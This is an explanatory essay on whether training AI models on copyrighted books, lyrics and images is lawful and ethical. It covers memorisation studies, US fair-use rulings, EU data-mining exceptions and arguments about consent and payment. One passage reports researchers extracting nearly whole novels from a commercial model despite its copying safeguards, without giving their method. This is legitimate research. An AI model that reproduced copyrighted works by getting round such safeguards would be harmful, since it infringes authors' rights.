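Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this measure to 200 books from Books3 and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They chose half of the books at random. The other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. They tested a new passage every ten characters through each book, then calculated how much of the book fell within continuations that the model would produce with at least a given probability.

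| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | First Harry Potter novel | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | First Harry Potter novel | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | First Harry Potter novel | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
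| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on Books3. For 43% of the first Harry Potter novel, Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce the text word for word at least half the time when given the preceding 50 tokens. This would not be a practical way to pirate the novel, since the user would already need much of it. But the researchers also got the model to write a nearly exact copy of the whole book from its first few words.

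That was an extreme case. For most of the books, Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 2% of the text from Llama 3.1 70B, even when they counted every continuation with a probability of at least 0.1%. There were many exceptions, including *1984*, which the model had memorised almost completely, and *The Alchemist*, of which they could extract about 49%.

To check that the model was not simply good at guessing, the researchers ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Llama was trained. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the 0.1% threshold. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, likewise reproduced only widely copied passages from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, such as Bible verses.

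Fame probably explains much of the difference between books, because people copy and quote popular ones online, so the same words appear many times in the training data. A model can also reproduce more of a book when given a longer prompt. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. A low score in the standard test therefore does not prove that the model can't reproduce the book.

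Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the authors' suit against Meta, wrote *Sandman Slim*. Meta used the book without asking, as it did J. K. Rowling's, but its model can reproduce almost none of *Sandman Slim*. Rowling has the same complaint about consent as Kadrey, but a much stronger one about copying.

### Why a model cannot store everything

Most works cannot be retrieved from the models in any quantity, but some can be retrieved almost whole. These results fit neither of the descriptions given in court, where authors have called the models giant copying machines and companies have said that the models contain only statistical correlations.

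A rough calculation shows why the first description must be wrong. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits of information per weight. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights could hold about 30 gigabytes, or the plain text of roughly 70,000 novels as long as the first Harry Potter. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion tokens, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which is equivalent to 150 million such novels. The estimate comes from much smaller models and ignores compression, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. The estimated capacity is still more than enough to hold a few hundred books.

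### Later studies

Exact matching misses copies with trivial changes, such as a different comma. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute, on Wikipedia and found that allowing for small differences raised the share of passages they could extract from 1.42% to 2.57% (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026).

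Counting very short matches causes the opposite error, overstating memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the same model passages from Wikipedia entries it had seen in training and from entries written later. When the test required only ten matching tokens, the model completed the unseen passages about 24% as often as the seen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just good prediction.

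Commercial products have safeguards against copying, but these do not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained nearly all of two copyrighted novels from one of the four commercial models they tested in 2025, though most of their experiments yielded 10% of a book or less. Image generators can also reproduce pictures from their training data, and Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) analyse this process mathematically in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*.

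The largest recent figures are in dispute. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper, who helped to develop rival measures, objects that the study counted matches of only five words, while researchers normally require about 37. The study also did not run the same test on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many matches arise by chance. Cooper accepts that some of the longer matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. But in 24 of its 243 results, the study reports that a model had memorised 20–51% of a book, although it found no response that matched the passage in question for more than 20 words in a row. Cooper published his criticism because people preparing copyright lawsuits had asked him about using the study as evidence.

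## Is it lawful to train on copyrighted work without permission?

The question has no general answer yet in the United States. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that AI companies had made fair use of books in training, but they gave different reasons, and one warned that such training will often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a rival's work. A European Union statute permits much of this copying unless the copyright owner objects, but European judges disagree about whether a finished model can itself be an illegal copy.

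### The four fair-use factors

American copyright law has no specific exception for training. AI companies rely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors, which the law firm Klehr Harrison's *In a First of Its Kind Ruling* lists:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
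3. how much of the work the copier used, and how substantial that part was
4. the effect on the work's value or potential market

Judges do not add up points. They usually give most weight to the fourth factor, and then to the first.

Under the first factor, a judge asks whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character and does not simply replace the original. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search tool that showed readers only snippets. The Supreme Court was stricter in 2023, in a case about a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol had based on a photograph. Warhol's foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine, and the photographer licensed her pictures in the same way, so the portrait's new style was not enough to make that use fair.

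The second factor gives novels more protection than factual works. The third counts against someone who copies a whole work, unless the new purpose requires copying all of it. The fourth traditionally concerns people who buy or read the copy instead of the original.

The fair use factors do not include the author's consent. If the use is fair, the company needs no permission and owes no payment, even if the author has refused.

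In May 2025 the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress but cannot bind judges, concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) lists the factors the Office thought relevant, including whether the developer got the material unlawfully, what the model does, and how it affects the market for the works.

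### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on their books. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each use the company had made of its copies.

Alsup found the training itself "exceedingly transformative", because the models learned from the books to produce new text. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work, and he said the case would have been different if they had.

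He also approved of Anthropic scanning the printed books it had bought, because each digital copy replaced a paper one and the company did not share it with anyone else. Many of these books were secondhand, so their authors would have earned nothing from the purchase.

Alsup held, however, that it was not fair use for Anthropic to keep millions of pirated books in a permanent library, including some it had decided not to use for training. He also held that buying a copy later would not excuse the earlier piracy.

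He then allowed the owners of the pirated books to sue as a group. American law lets a court award damages without proof of loss, from $750 to $150,000 per work depending on how deliberate the infringement was. The group's claim covered 482,460 works, so Anthropic risked damages of at least $362 million and, in theory, as much as $72 billion. It agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The payment comes to about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees and other costs, and authors often have to share it with their publishers.

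The settlement covered far fewer works than the seven million pirated copies, partly because many of the copies were duplicates. It also covered only books whose copyright owners had registered them in the United States within certain time limits, which excluded many authors, especially foreign ones.

Anthropic paid the settlement because of how it had obtained and kept the books. Alsup had already held that the training was lawful, though people sometimes describe the settlement as payment for it. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw any models. The settlement gives it no licence for future training and leaves authors free to sue over Claude's output. It also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's view of fair use.

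### Kadrey v. Meta

Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same federal district, decided a similar case two days after Alsup. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but said he was not declaring such training lawful in general. He wrote that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and had not gathered evidence for the right one.

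The plaintiffs' first argument about market harm was that Llama could reproduce their books. Tests with prompts designed to extract text had produced no more than about 50 words from any one book. This result fits the later memorisation tests on *Sandman Slim*.

The authors also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because a copier always avoids paying a fee, so if the lost fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would count against every fair use. Alsup had also refused to count lost fees for training.

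Chhabria thought the market dilution argument might have won. Under this theory, a model can harm authors by flooding their market with competing works, even if none of those works copies a sentence. Suppose a developer trains a model on all 100 gardening guides on sale, and people use it to produce 10,000 more, each with its own wording. Buyers then find it harder to locate the original guides, or they settle for a cheaper one, and the human authors' sales fall. None of the new guides infringes anybody's copyright. But the developer copied the original guides to build the model, and under the dilution theory the fall in sales counts against that copying.

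Chhabria expected the harm to vary between markets. Readers who want a book by a famous novelist will probably still buy it, while large numbers of machine-written romances or spy stories could crowd out a newcomer. The Copyright Office had also endorsed the theory in its report the month before.

Alsup thought such competition was irrelevant. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting to schools teaching children to write well because the children may grow up to write competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison in his own ruling, because one person with a model can produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the time a human author would need. He thought judges could not ignore a difference that large.

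Neither judge had to test the dilution theory against good evidence. The plaintiffs in the Meta case had barely mentioned dilution, and they did not rebut Meta's evidence that Llama's release had not reduced their sales. An author who tried again would need to show that they lost sales because of the copying. The causal link could be hard to prove, because a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books might also write passable romance novels.

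The two judges also differed over piracy. Alsup treated building a pirated library as a separate use. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were meant for, and did not think that piracy alone decided whether the use was fair. He left for later a claim that Meta had also distributed pirated books while downloading them.

### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training considered a search engine that did not generate text. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built it to answer lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions. ROSS's main competitor was Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each opinion.

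Nobody owns the copyright in American judicial opinions, but Thomson Reuters claimed copyright in its headnotes to them. According to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages that the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers turned thousands of headnotes into questions, and the "great" answers were usually the passages that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. ROSS then used the memos to train its program to recognise which passages answer which questions.

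The lower court found that for 2,243 headnotes, the contractor's questions were so close to Westlaw's wording, and so unlike the judicial opinions, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the decision against ROSS in an opinion by Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves.

Montgomery-Reeves first held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, since the editors had to choose which points to cover and how to express them. On fair use, ROSS's best argument was that its customers never saw the headnotes. She accepted that training was an intermediate step that "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). But she found the use "minimally transformative" at best, because ROSS ultimately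 used the headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw, to help people find relevant law.

Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains how Judge Montgomery-Reeves distinguished ROSS's case from the precedents it relied on. Google's book search could lead readers to buy the books, but ROSS wanted its customers to stop using Westlaw. In several older software cases, judges had allowed a company to copy a program because it had no other way to reach the parts that copyright does not protect. ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions, but it used the headnotes because they saved work, and Montgomery-Reeves wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

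The second factor slightly favoured ROSS because the headnotes were published and largely factual. The third went against ROSS. It had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but it had no need to take any, and each one is a complete work. The appeals court disagreed here with the lower court, which had counted the third factor in ROSS's favour. The fourth also went against ROSS, which had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw and won over some Westlaw customers.

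How ROSS had tried to get access to Westlaw played only a small part. Its staff had hidden who they worked for, and one attempt involved an investor's login details. Montgomery-Reeves wrote in a footnote that, if good faith still matters to fair use, this behaviour counted against the company.

### Does the ROSS decision reach generative AI?

Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS's program "was not a generative AI", because it created no new expression, and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She did not decide whether training a chatbot is fair use.

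Rights-holders nevertheless see the decision as a warning to chatbot companies. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents them, made this case in the post *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). The court looked past the technical step of training to the purpose of the finished product. If other judges do the same, a company cannot call its copying transformative merely because a model learned from the copies and users never saw them.

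Thomson Reuters unexpectedly supports the narrow reading. "This is not a generative AI case," its lawyers wrote in their appeal brief, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. They conceded that AI companies might sometimes make fair use of copyrighted content, but not to create a commercial substitute for the original.

The narrow reading is right about what the court decided, but the court's method could still matter in other cases. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect it to be tested almost immediately. The results would probably vary with the work and the product. A chatbot that summarises the day's news serves much the same purpose as a newspaper, but one that helps an accountant with a spreadsheet serves a different purpose from the novels in its training data. AI companies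 can also argue that they need human writing to teach a model language, whereas ROSS had a free alternative. Their opponents will answer that the companies could have used licensed or out-of-copyright text.

Some critics think the court was wrong even about ROSS. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance, which supports broad fair use, objects mainly to the court's treatment of merger. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect an expression when there are very few ways to express the underlying idea. A short, accurate statement of a legal rule might well be an example.

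The decision binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Judges in California and New York, where authors and publishers have brought most of the important cases about generative models, may follow it but do not have to.

### Europe's exceptions for data mining

The European Union uses specific exceptions to copyright rather than a general test like fair use. A 2019 directive has two for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns. The first lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners cannot opt out. The second lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For material on the web, the reservation should be machine-readable.

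An owner's silence therefore has a legal effect that it lacks in the United States. A company may generally mine a public web page unless the owner has properly opted out. Since few European sites have refused AI training, the exception covers much material. It does not cover pirated books, because the company has no lawful access to them. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training material.

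Owners can lose these cases by opting out in the wrong form. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, which compiled the collection of picture links, for downloading one of his photographs to check that it matched its caption. His picture agency's website prohibited automated downloading, but only in ordinary English. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court rejected his claim, partly because it did not consider those words machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy.

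Britain, which has left the EU, allows data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so a company that trained a commercial model there on unlicensed work would struggle to defend itself. Most big developers can avoid the problem by training elsewhere.

### Is the model itself a copy?

Two European rulings in November 2025 concerned the finished model more than the training. The German music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word in response to simple requests. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and were therefore copies in law. The judges did not think it mattered that the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread across the weights, since a user could easily retrieve them.

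OpenAI relied on the data-mining exception. The court accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes while preparing training data. But it held that memorising a whole lyric in a model goes beyond extracting information about patterns, and harms the owner's ability to sell the work. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the output, because the user had only asked a simple question. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

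If other courts follow the Munich ruling, respecting opt-outs will not be enough to avoid infringing copyright. A developer could train on a song whose owner had never objected and still infringe if the model memorized it.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim over the output after Stability blocked the prompts that produced it. Getty was left with the argument that Stability had brought an illegal copy into the country by offering the model there.

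Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that a model could in principle be an "infringing copy" even though it is not a physical object. But she decided that Stable Diffusion was not one, because its weights did not store any of Getty's pictures and never had. Getty won a limited victory on trademarks because early versions of the model had sometimes produced images with the Getty watermark. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

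The rulings conflict less than they appear to. GEMA showed that the model reproduced particular lyrics almost word for word, while Getty did not try to prove that Stable Diffusion had stored particular photographs. Since models memorise some works and not others, each court could be right about the works before it. The legal disagreement would be sharper if a British judge had to consider a model that could reproduce a whole song.

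The EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions for all member states. Its first major case on generative AI is *Like Company v. Google*, which a Hungarian court referred to it in 2025. A news publisher had complained that Google's chatbot reproduced much of an article. The Hungarian judges asked whether training a chatbot involves copying in the legal sense, whether the data-mining exception covers it, and whether the provider is responsible when the chatbot's answer repeats a publisher's text.

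### What each ruling turned on

| Ruling | How the developer got the data | What the model contained or produced | Harm to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Decisive for the pirated library | No infringing output alleged | Judge rejected dilution |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Piracy considered but not decisive | Only short fragments of the books | Decisive, as the authors had too little evidence |
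| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* | Minor | No headnotes shown to users, but this did not help ROSS | Decisive, together with the similar purpose |
| *Kneschke v. LAION* | Decisive, as the opt-out was not machine-readable | Not at issue | Minor |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Minor | Decisive, as the models had memorised the lyrics | Supported the decision |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | Training claim dropped | Decisive, as the model stored no pictures | Not at issue |

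A developer can therefore reduce some legal risks without asking any author for permission. It can buy books instead of pirating them, respect machine-readable opt-outs, and stop its models from reproducing long passages. A market dilution claim would be harder to avoid. If judges accept that theory, a developer that obtained every book lawfully and never reproduced a page could still lose because books generated with its model compete for sales.

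### The combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

The most closely watched American case is still undecided. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the case combines about a dozen lawsuits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, including those the Authors Guild and the New York Times brought in 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying that leads to competing products. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial.

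People and organisations outside the case have filed 56 briefs to advise him. In *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Kang (2026) counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the companies and eight for neither side. At least 44 discuss market dilution.

The Association of American Publishers warns of lost revenue and visibility as AI-generated books flood the market. Unions of writers and performers quote an early OpenAI employee's prediction that better models would make genre fiction authors more worried about being replaced on Amazon. On this theory, better output strengthens the legal case against training.

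The Authors Alliance, for which Kang writes, calls dilution "ordinary competition". In its view, the fourth factor covers uses that replace an author's protected expression, not new books that appeal to the same readers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues, for example, that Julia Quinn has no right to keep AI-assisted romances off the market if they copy nothing from her, even if readers buy them instead of her *Bridgerton* novels. The Authors Alliance also fears that judges would later apply the theory to human authors, since "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it".

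Both sides have a reasonable argument. The fourth factor, the effect of the use on the market for the work, is worded broadly enough to cover Chhabria's theory. But copyright has never protected authors from rivals who borrow only their ideas or genre, and the theory would indirectly give them some of that protection.

The briefs also differ on lost licence fees. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that a robust market for training licences already exists, citing deals with the Associated Press, the New York Times and major record companies. The law professor Matthew Sag, who supports neither party, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that licences which companies buy to gain access to material, or to avoid a lawsuit, do not prove that a broader market exists, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. His argument is more convincing for the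 open web, where millions of people own the material, than for news archives or music catalogues, which a few large companies control.

The plaintiffs may do better on this point in New York than authors did in California. In 1994 the appeals court above Stein ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their research. The court counted the lost licence fees as harm because publishers had already set up a workable way to sell such licences. Both the Copyright Alliance and Sag cite the decision.

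Stein will also have to decide how much piracy matters. The Copyright Alliance wants it to weigh heavily against fair use when a company knew its source was illegal. Sag, like Chhabria, does not treat the acquisition as a separate use, and would consider it under the fourth factor.

One of Stein's decisions has weakened the legal effect of refusing crawlers. The publisher Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI had broken the law against bypassing technical protections by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files. According to Kang, Stein dismissed the claim because such instructions are "merely requests" and do not control access to the work. An American publisher who refuses crawlers this way can still sue for copyright infringement, but the refusal lacks the force of a valid opt-out in the EU.

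Stein has not yet approved the authors' request to sue as a group, and the decision will affect how many of them could benefit from a victory. The losing side will almost certainly appeal. No American appeals court has ruled on whether training a generative model is fair use, and the Supreme Court may eventually have to decide the question.

### Credit for open-source code

Few of these cases help the programmers whose main complaint is that the models do not credit them. Their licences usually allow anyone to copy the code, so they have no lost sales or licence fees to show. In *Doe v. GitHub*, a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022 over the coding assistant Copilot, partly under an American law against removing copyright notices. In 2024 the judge dismissed that claim because they had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code, and they appealed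 that ruling. He let them pursue a claim that the companies had broken the terms of the open-source licences, which is closer to their complaint about credit.

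## Is training without consent wrong even where it is lawful?

If a judge rules that a company made fair use of a book, the author has no legal claim over that use but may still have a moral one. Breaking a promise to a friend or taking credit for a colleague's idea can be wrong without being illegal. Conversely, someone who photocopies the manual for a long-discontinued sewing machine may infringe copyright without harming anybody.

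*ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, says that people discussing generative AI confuse whether it is legal with whether it is ethical. The essay says AI companies have used artists' work unethically, but opposes expanding copyright to stop them. The law is an especially poor guide to the ethics here because most of it predates generative models, as the forum post *Some Thoughts on AI Art* points out.

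### Permission, credit and payment

In 2023 more than 15,000 writers endorsed an open letter asking AI companies for consent, credit and compensation, as Sun recounts in *The Law and Ethics of AI Creativity* (2024). Critics usually make these demands together, but a company can meet one and ignore the others. If it licenses a newspaper's archive, it has the owner's permission, yet the reporters may get neither money nor credit. A tax on AI companies could pay authors without anyone asking their permission. Many open-source programmers want only credit.

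The permission claim is about control, so someone who makes it might refuse any fee. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, participants described training without consent as "theft", and one was especially worried about having no way to opt out. Enough money would settle the payment claim, which is about a share of the proceeds.

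The credit claim is easiest to see in academic work. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a scholar who asks a chatbot to draft a paragraph. The result closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by someone called Smith, which the developer used in training but the scholar has never read. The scholar gets credit for Smith's idea. Disclosing the use of a chatbot would correct that, but Smith would still get no credit.

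It is hard to know whether Smith has lost anything. One obscure paper has so little influence on a model that the model might have produced the same idea without it. Earp and colleagues think the complaint is stronger for the author of a well-known paper in a small field, whose work probably shaped the answer.

### Goetze's argument that training is theft

In *AI Art is Theft* (2024), the philosopher Trystan Goetze defends the artists' accusation, arguing that developers steal the artists' labour. Goetze accepts that training is unlike a museum heist, because the artist keeps the picture, and that it is not mainly plagiarism, because image generators seldom reproduce a whole picture.

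The argument draws on the 17th-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people come to own things by working on them. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People own themselves, and therefore their labour.
2. Someone who mixes their labour with materials they are free to use owns the result.
3. Artists do this when they turn shared materials, such as stories and techniques, into a picture.
4. Anyone who takes another person's property without permission and makes a product from it is a thief, even if they add work of their own.
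5. Developers took billions of pictures from the web without the artists' permission and made image generators from them.

Goetze compares the developer to someone who steals a farmer's grain and bakes a cake with it.

Few people would dispute that developers took the pictures without asking. Locke's idea that people own whatever they mix their labour with is less certain. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or merely wastes the juice. Goetze mentions this criticism but assumes that Locke's defenders can answer it.

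Locke's idea is harder still to extend from fields to pictures, because an artist who owns a picture can stop other people from making certain marks with their own paper and ink, while a farmer who owns a field leaves them free to use their own land. In *A Critique of Moore’s Intellectual Property Theory*, Gamrot (2025) challenges Adam Moore, a leading defender of Lockean intellectual property, on what kind of thing the owner is supposed to own. Moore has since published another defence with AI in mind, according to Schwartz's *Professor advocates for intellectual property rights in world of AI* (2026).

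The comparison with stolen grain also assumes part of what Goetze needs to prove. Owning a work does not mean controlling every use of it. A novelist cannot forbid readers to learn from her plots, or a critic to quote a sentence in a hostile review. Training is theft only if it is one of the uses an owner is entitled to control.

Goetze recognises that the argument could imply that all artists are thieves, since they learn from one another's work. Goetze replies that artists share pictures on the understanding that other people will take inspiration from them. That understanding did not cover the mass collection of pictures to build image generators, so the developers had to ask permission. Goetze adds that the generators take opportunities from artists who are already badly off, enrich large companies, and damage artists' self-respect by ignoring their wishes on a huge scale.

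The point about shared understandings is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it makes Locke's theory of property largely unnecessary, because people can reasonably expect others to respect the terms on which they shared something, whether or not they own it. The point about lost opportunities has little to do with consent. Goetze accepts that this injustice would persist even if developers paid royalties, and a model trained only on licensed pictures could put just as many illustrators out of work.

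### The comparison with a human student

Defenders of training reply that a model learns from published work much as a student does, and students need no licence. Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, makes this case for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The blogger giovanh (2025), in *Why training AI can't be IP theft*, argues that copyright reserves only certain rights, such as copying, and that learning is not one of them. On this view, authors could not sensibly reserve it either, because nobody can let people look at a picture while forbidding them to learn from it.

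That is true of people, but software can display a picture, or index it for a search engine, without training a model on it. Some websites already allow search but refuse training. A rule could therefore restrict training without restricting what people may learn.

Such a rule still needs a reason for treating people and machines differently. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, discusses one from the philosopher James McIntyre. Even if authors had a strong right to control how others use their work, a human learner's freedom of thought would usually outweigh it, and a model has no such freedom. But McIntyre doubts that authors have such a strong right.

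Bozenhard's own proposal is that people, unlike models, are responsible for how they use others' work. Readers can blame a plagiarist or praise James Joyce for his use of Homer, but it makes no sense to blame or praise a model. The difference is real, but it is unclear why it should count against training, because the developers who choose the data are people too. Bozenhard replies that responsibility may be spread too widely among them.

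Scale is a better reason to distinguish training from a student's reading. Llama 3's training text was equivalent to about 150 million novels. Someone who read one novel a week for 60 years would finish about 3,100, so the model was trained on nearly 50,000 times as much. The purpose differs too, since a student learns in order to do their own work, while a company trains a model to sell its output to millions of customers.

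Scale can justify a different rule even when the activity is the same. In Britain, people generally don't need a licence to fish in the sea with a rod, but a commercial trawler does, because it can empty the fishing ground. By the same reasoning, the case for requiring permission depends on how much the models harm authors. If the models barely affected anyone's livelihood, the number of books they were trained on would matter much less.

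### "Nothing is taken away"

Bonner (2026), in *Changing the Conversation on Art + AI*, objects that theft means depriving someone of something, and the artist still has the picture. Goetze replies that theft can also mean using something without the consent of a person who has a claim to it. Bonner's definition is closer to ordinary usage, but people can wrong one another without taking anything away, as when someone slips into a half-empty cinema without paying or secretly copies a classmate's notes.

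Authors may also lose income, but that alone does not show that anyone has wronged them, since a baker who loses customers to a better bakery has no complaint. But authors object that AI companies built competing products out of their work and paid them nothing. The copyright blog Copyhype points out that AI companies pay their engineers, chip makers and electricity suppliers, and asks why only authors should have no right to negotiate.

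One answer is that a chip can do only one job at a time, while any number of people can use the same text. But the text took time to write, and the company profits from it. A stronger objection to Copyhype's reasoning is that it also covers many people who own no valuable copyrights, such as the low-paid workers who label data and remove disturbing material, whose work is also essential to the models. *ARTificial* warns that paying only for copyrighted work would favour one kind of labour over another.

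### Objecting without defending copyright

Someone can think that copyright lasts far too long, or reject intellectual property altogether, and still believe that training without consent is wrong. In the United States and the European Union, copyright in a new book generally lasts until 70 years after its author's death, but even a 20-year term would cover most of the web. A person who wants to abolish copyright can also object that the training is unfair.

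The artists in the interview study already follow rules of this kind. One participant described a taboo among fan artists on "tracing", or directly copying another fan artist's work without consent or credit. Using a drawing that somebody has offered as a base is acceptable. Fan artists often draw characters that belong to studios or publishers, so they can hardly justify this rule by copyright. Scholars likewise credit Charles Darwin even though his copyright expired long ago.

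An objection based on fairness, however, supports weaker claims than one based on ownership. It gives authors a reason to expect credit or a share of the profits, but it would not easily justify an absolute veto over what others do with a published work. A consistent sceptic about intellectual property would also want AI companies to share their models, which most of the leading developers keep secret.

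### What publishing permits

Anyone who publishes a work invites people to study it, but may not be inviting every later use. Mantia (2024), in *Training AI*, argues that the public web is free to access but not "free to use". Taken literally, this would rule out search engines, which most website owners have long welcomed because they bring readers. Goetze's appeal to what people understood when they shared their work is more workable.

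By that rule, someone who posted drawings in 2015 did not agree to help build an image generator. Authors who publish today know their work may be used for training, and some refuse in advance. *Don't train your model on my novel* found that the copyright pages of a sizeable minority of recent books include statements forbidding AI training. The statements probably have no legal force, but they make it hard to claim that publishing implies consent.

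Authors who don't object to training may have little choice. Bozenhard notes that Meta trains its models on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007, and that users in many countries have no practical way to opt out. An illustrator who finds clients through Instagram would have to give up that exposure to keep new work out of training.

### Who would gain from stronger copyright?

The obvious remedy for missing consent is a legal right to refuse. In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) propose a "learnright", an exclusive right to license copyrighted work for AI training. They argue that this right is justified because machines can process information so quickly and cheaply, and they expect the market to produce reasonable revenue sharing.

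Some critics who sympathise with artists expect publishers, record labels and studios to take most of the money, because they often own the copyright. *ARTificial* quotes Rebecca Giblin and Cory Doctorow, who compare giving creators more copyright to giving a bullied child extra lunch money, which the bullies also take. A publisher could demand training rights in every contract, and few new illustrators would be able to refuse. Elena Izyumenko, a law professor in Amsterdam, makes a similar argument about Europe, as Rijo reports in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (2026). Izyumenko warns that politicians may defend payments in the name of creators' human rights while the creators get little or nothing.

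Stronger rights could also restrict artists. giovanh argues that if people needed a licence for everything they learned from, only large companies could afford to make art. The learnright avoids this by covering only AI training. Proposals that target the output, such as the market dilution theory that Geddes (2026) discusses in *The New Art Forgers*, are riskier because judges might extend them to human artists.

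These are good reasons to doubt that a learnright would help most artists, but unfair contracts are partly a reason to reform them. Illustrators and self-published authors who keep their copyright could gain if developers were willing to deal with them individually. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) suggests developers seldom are, since most licensing happens between the largest developers and the largest rights-holders.

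### Levies and collective licences

Open Future, a European think tank, proposes collective payment instead. Companies that sell access to AI models in the EU would pay a percentage of their revenue from those sales into a fund. Most of the fund would go to creators and rights-holders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers that they could not sign away. Another share would go to libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. In return, rights-holders could no longer opt publicly available work out of training, though they could still put it behind a paywall and license it.

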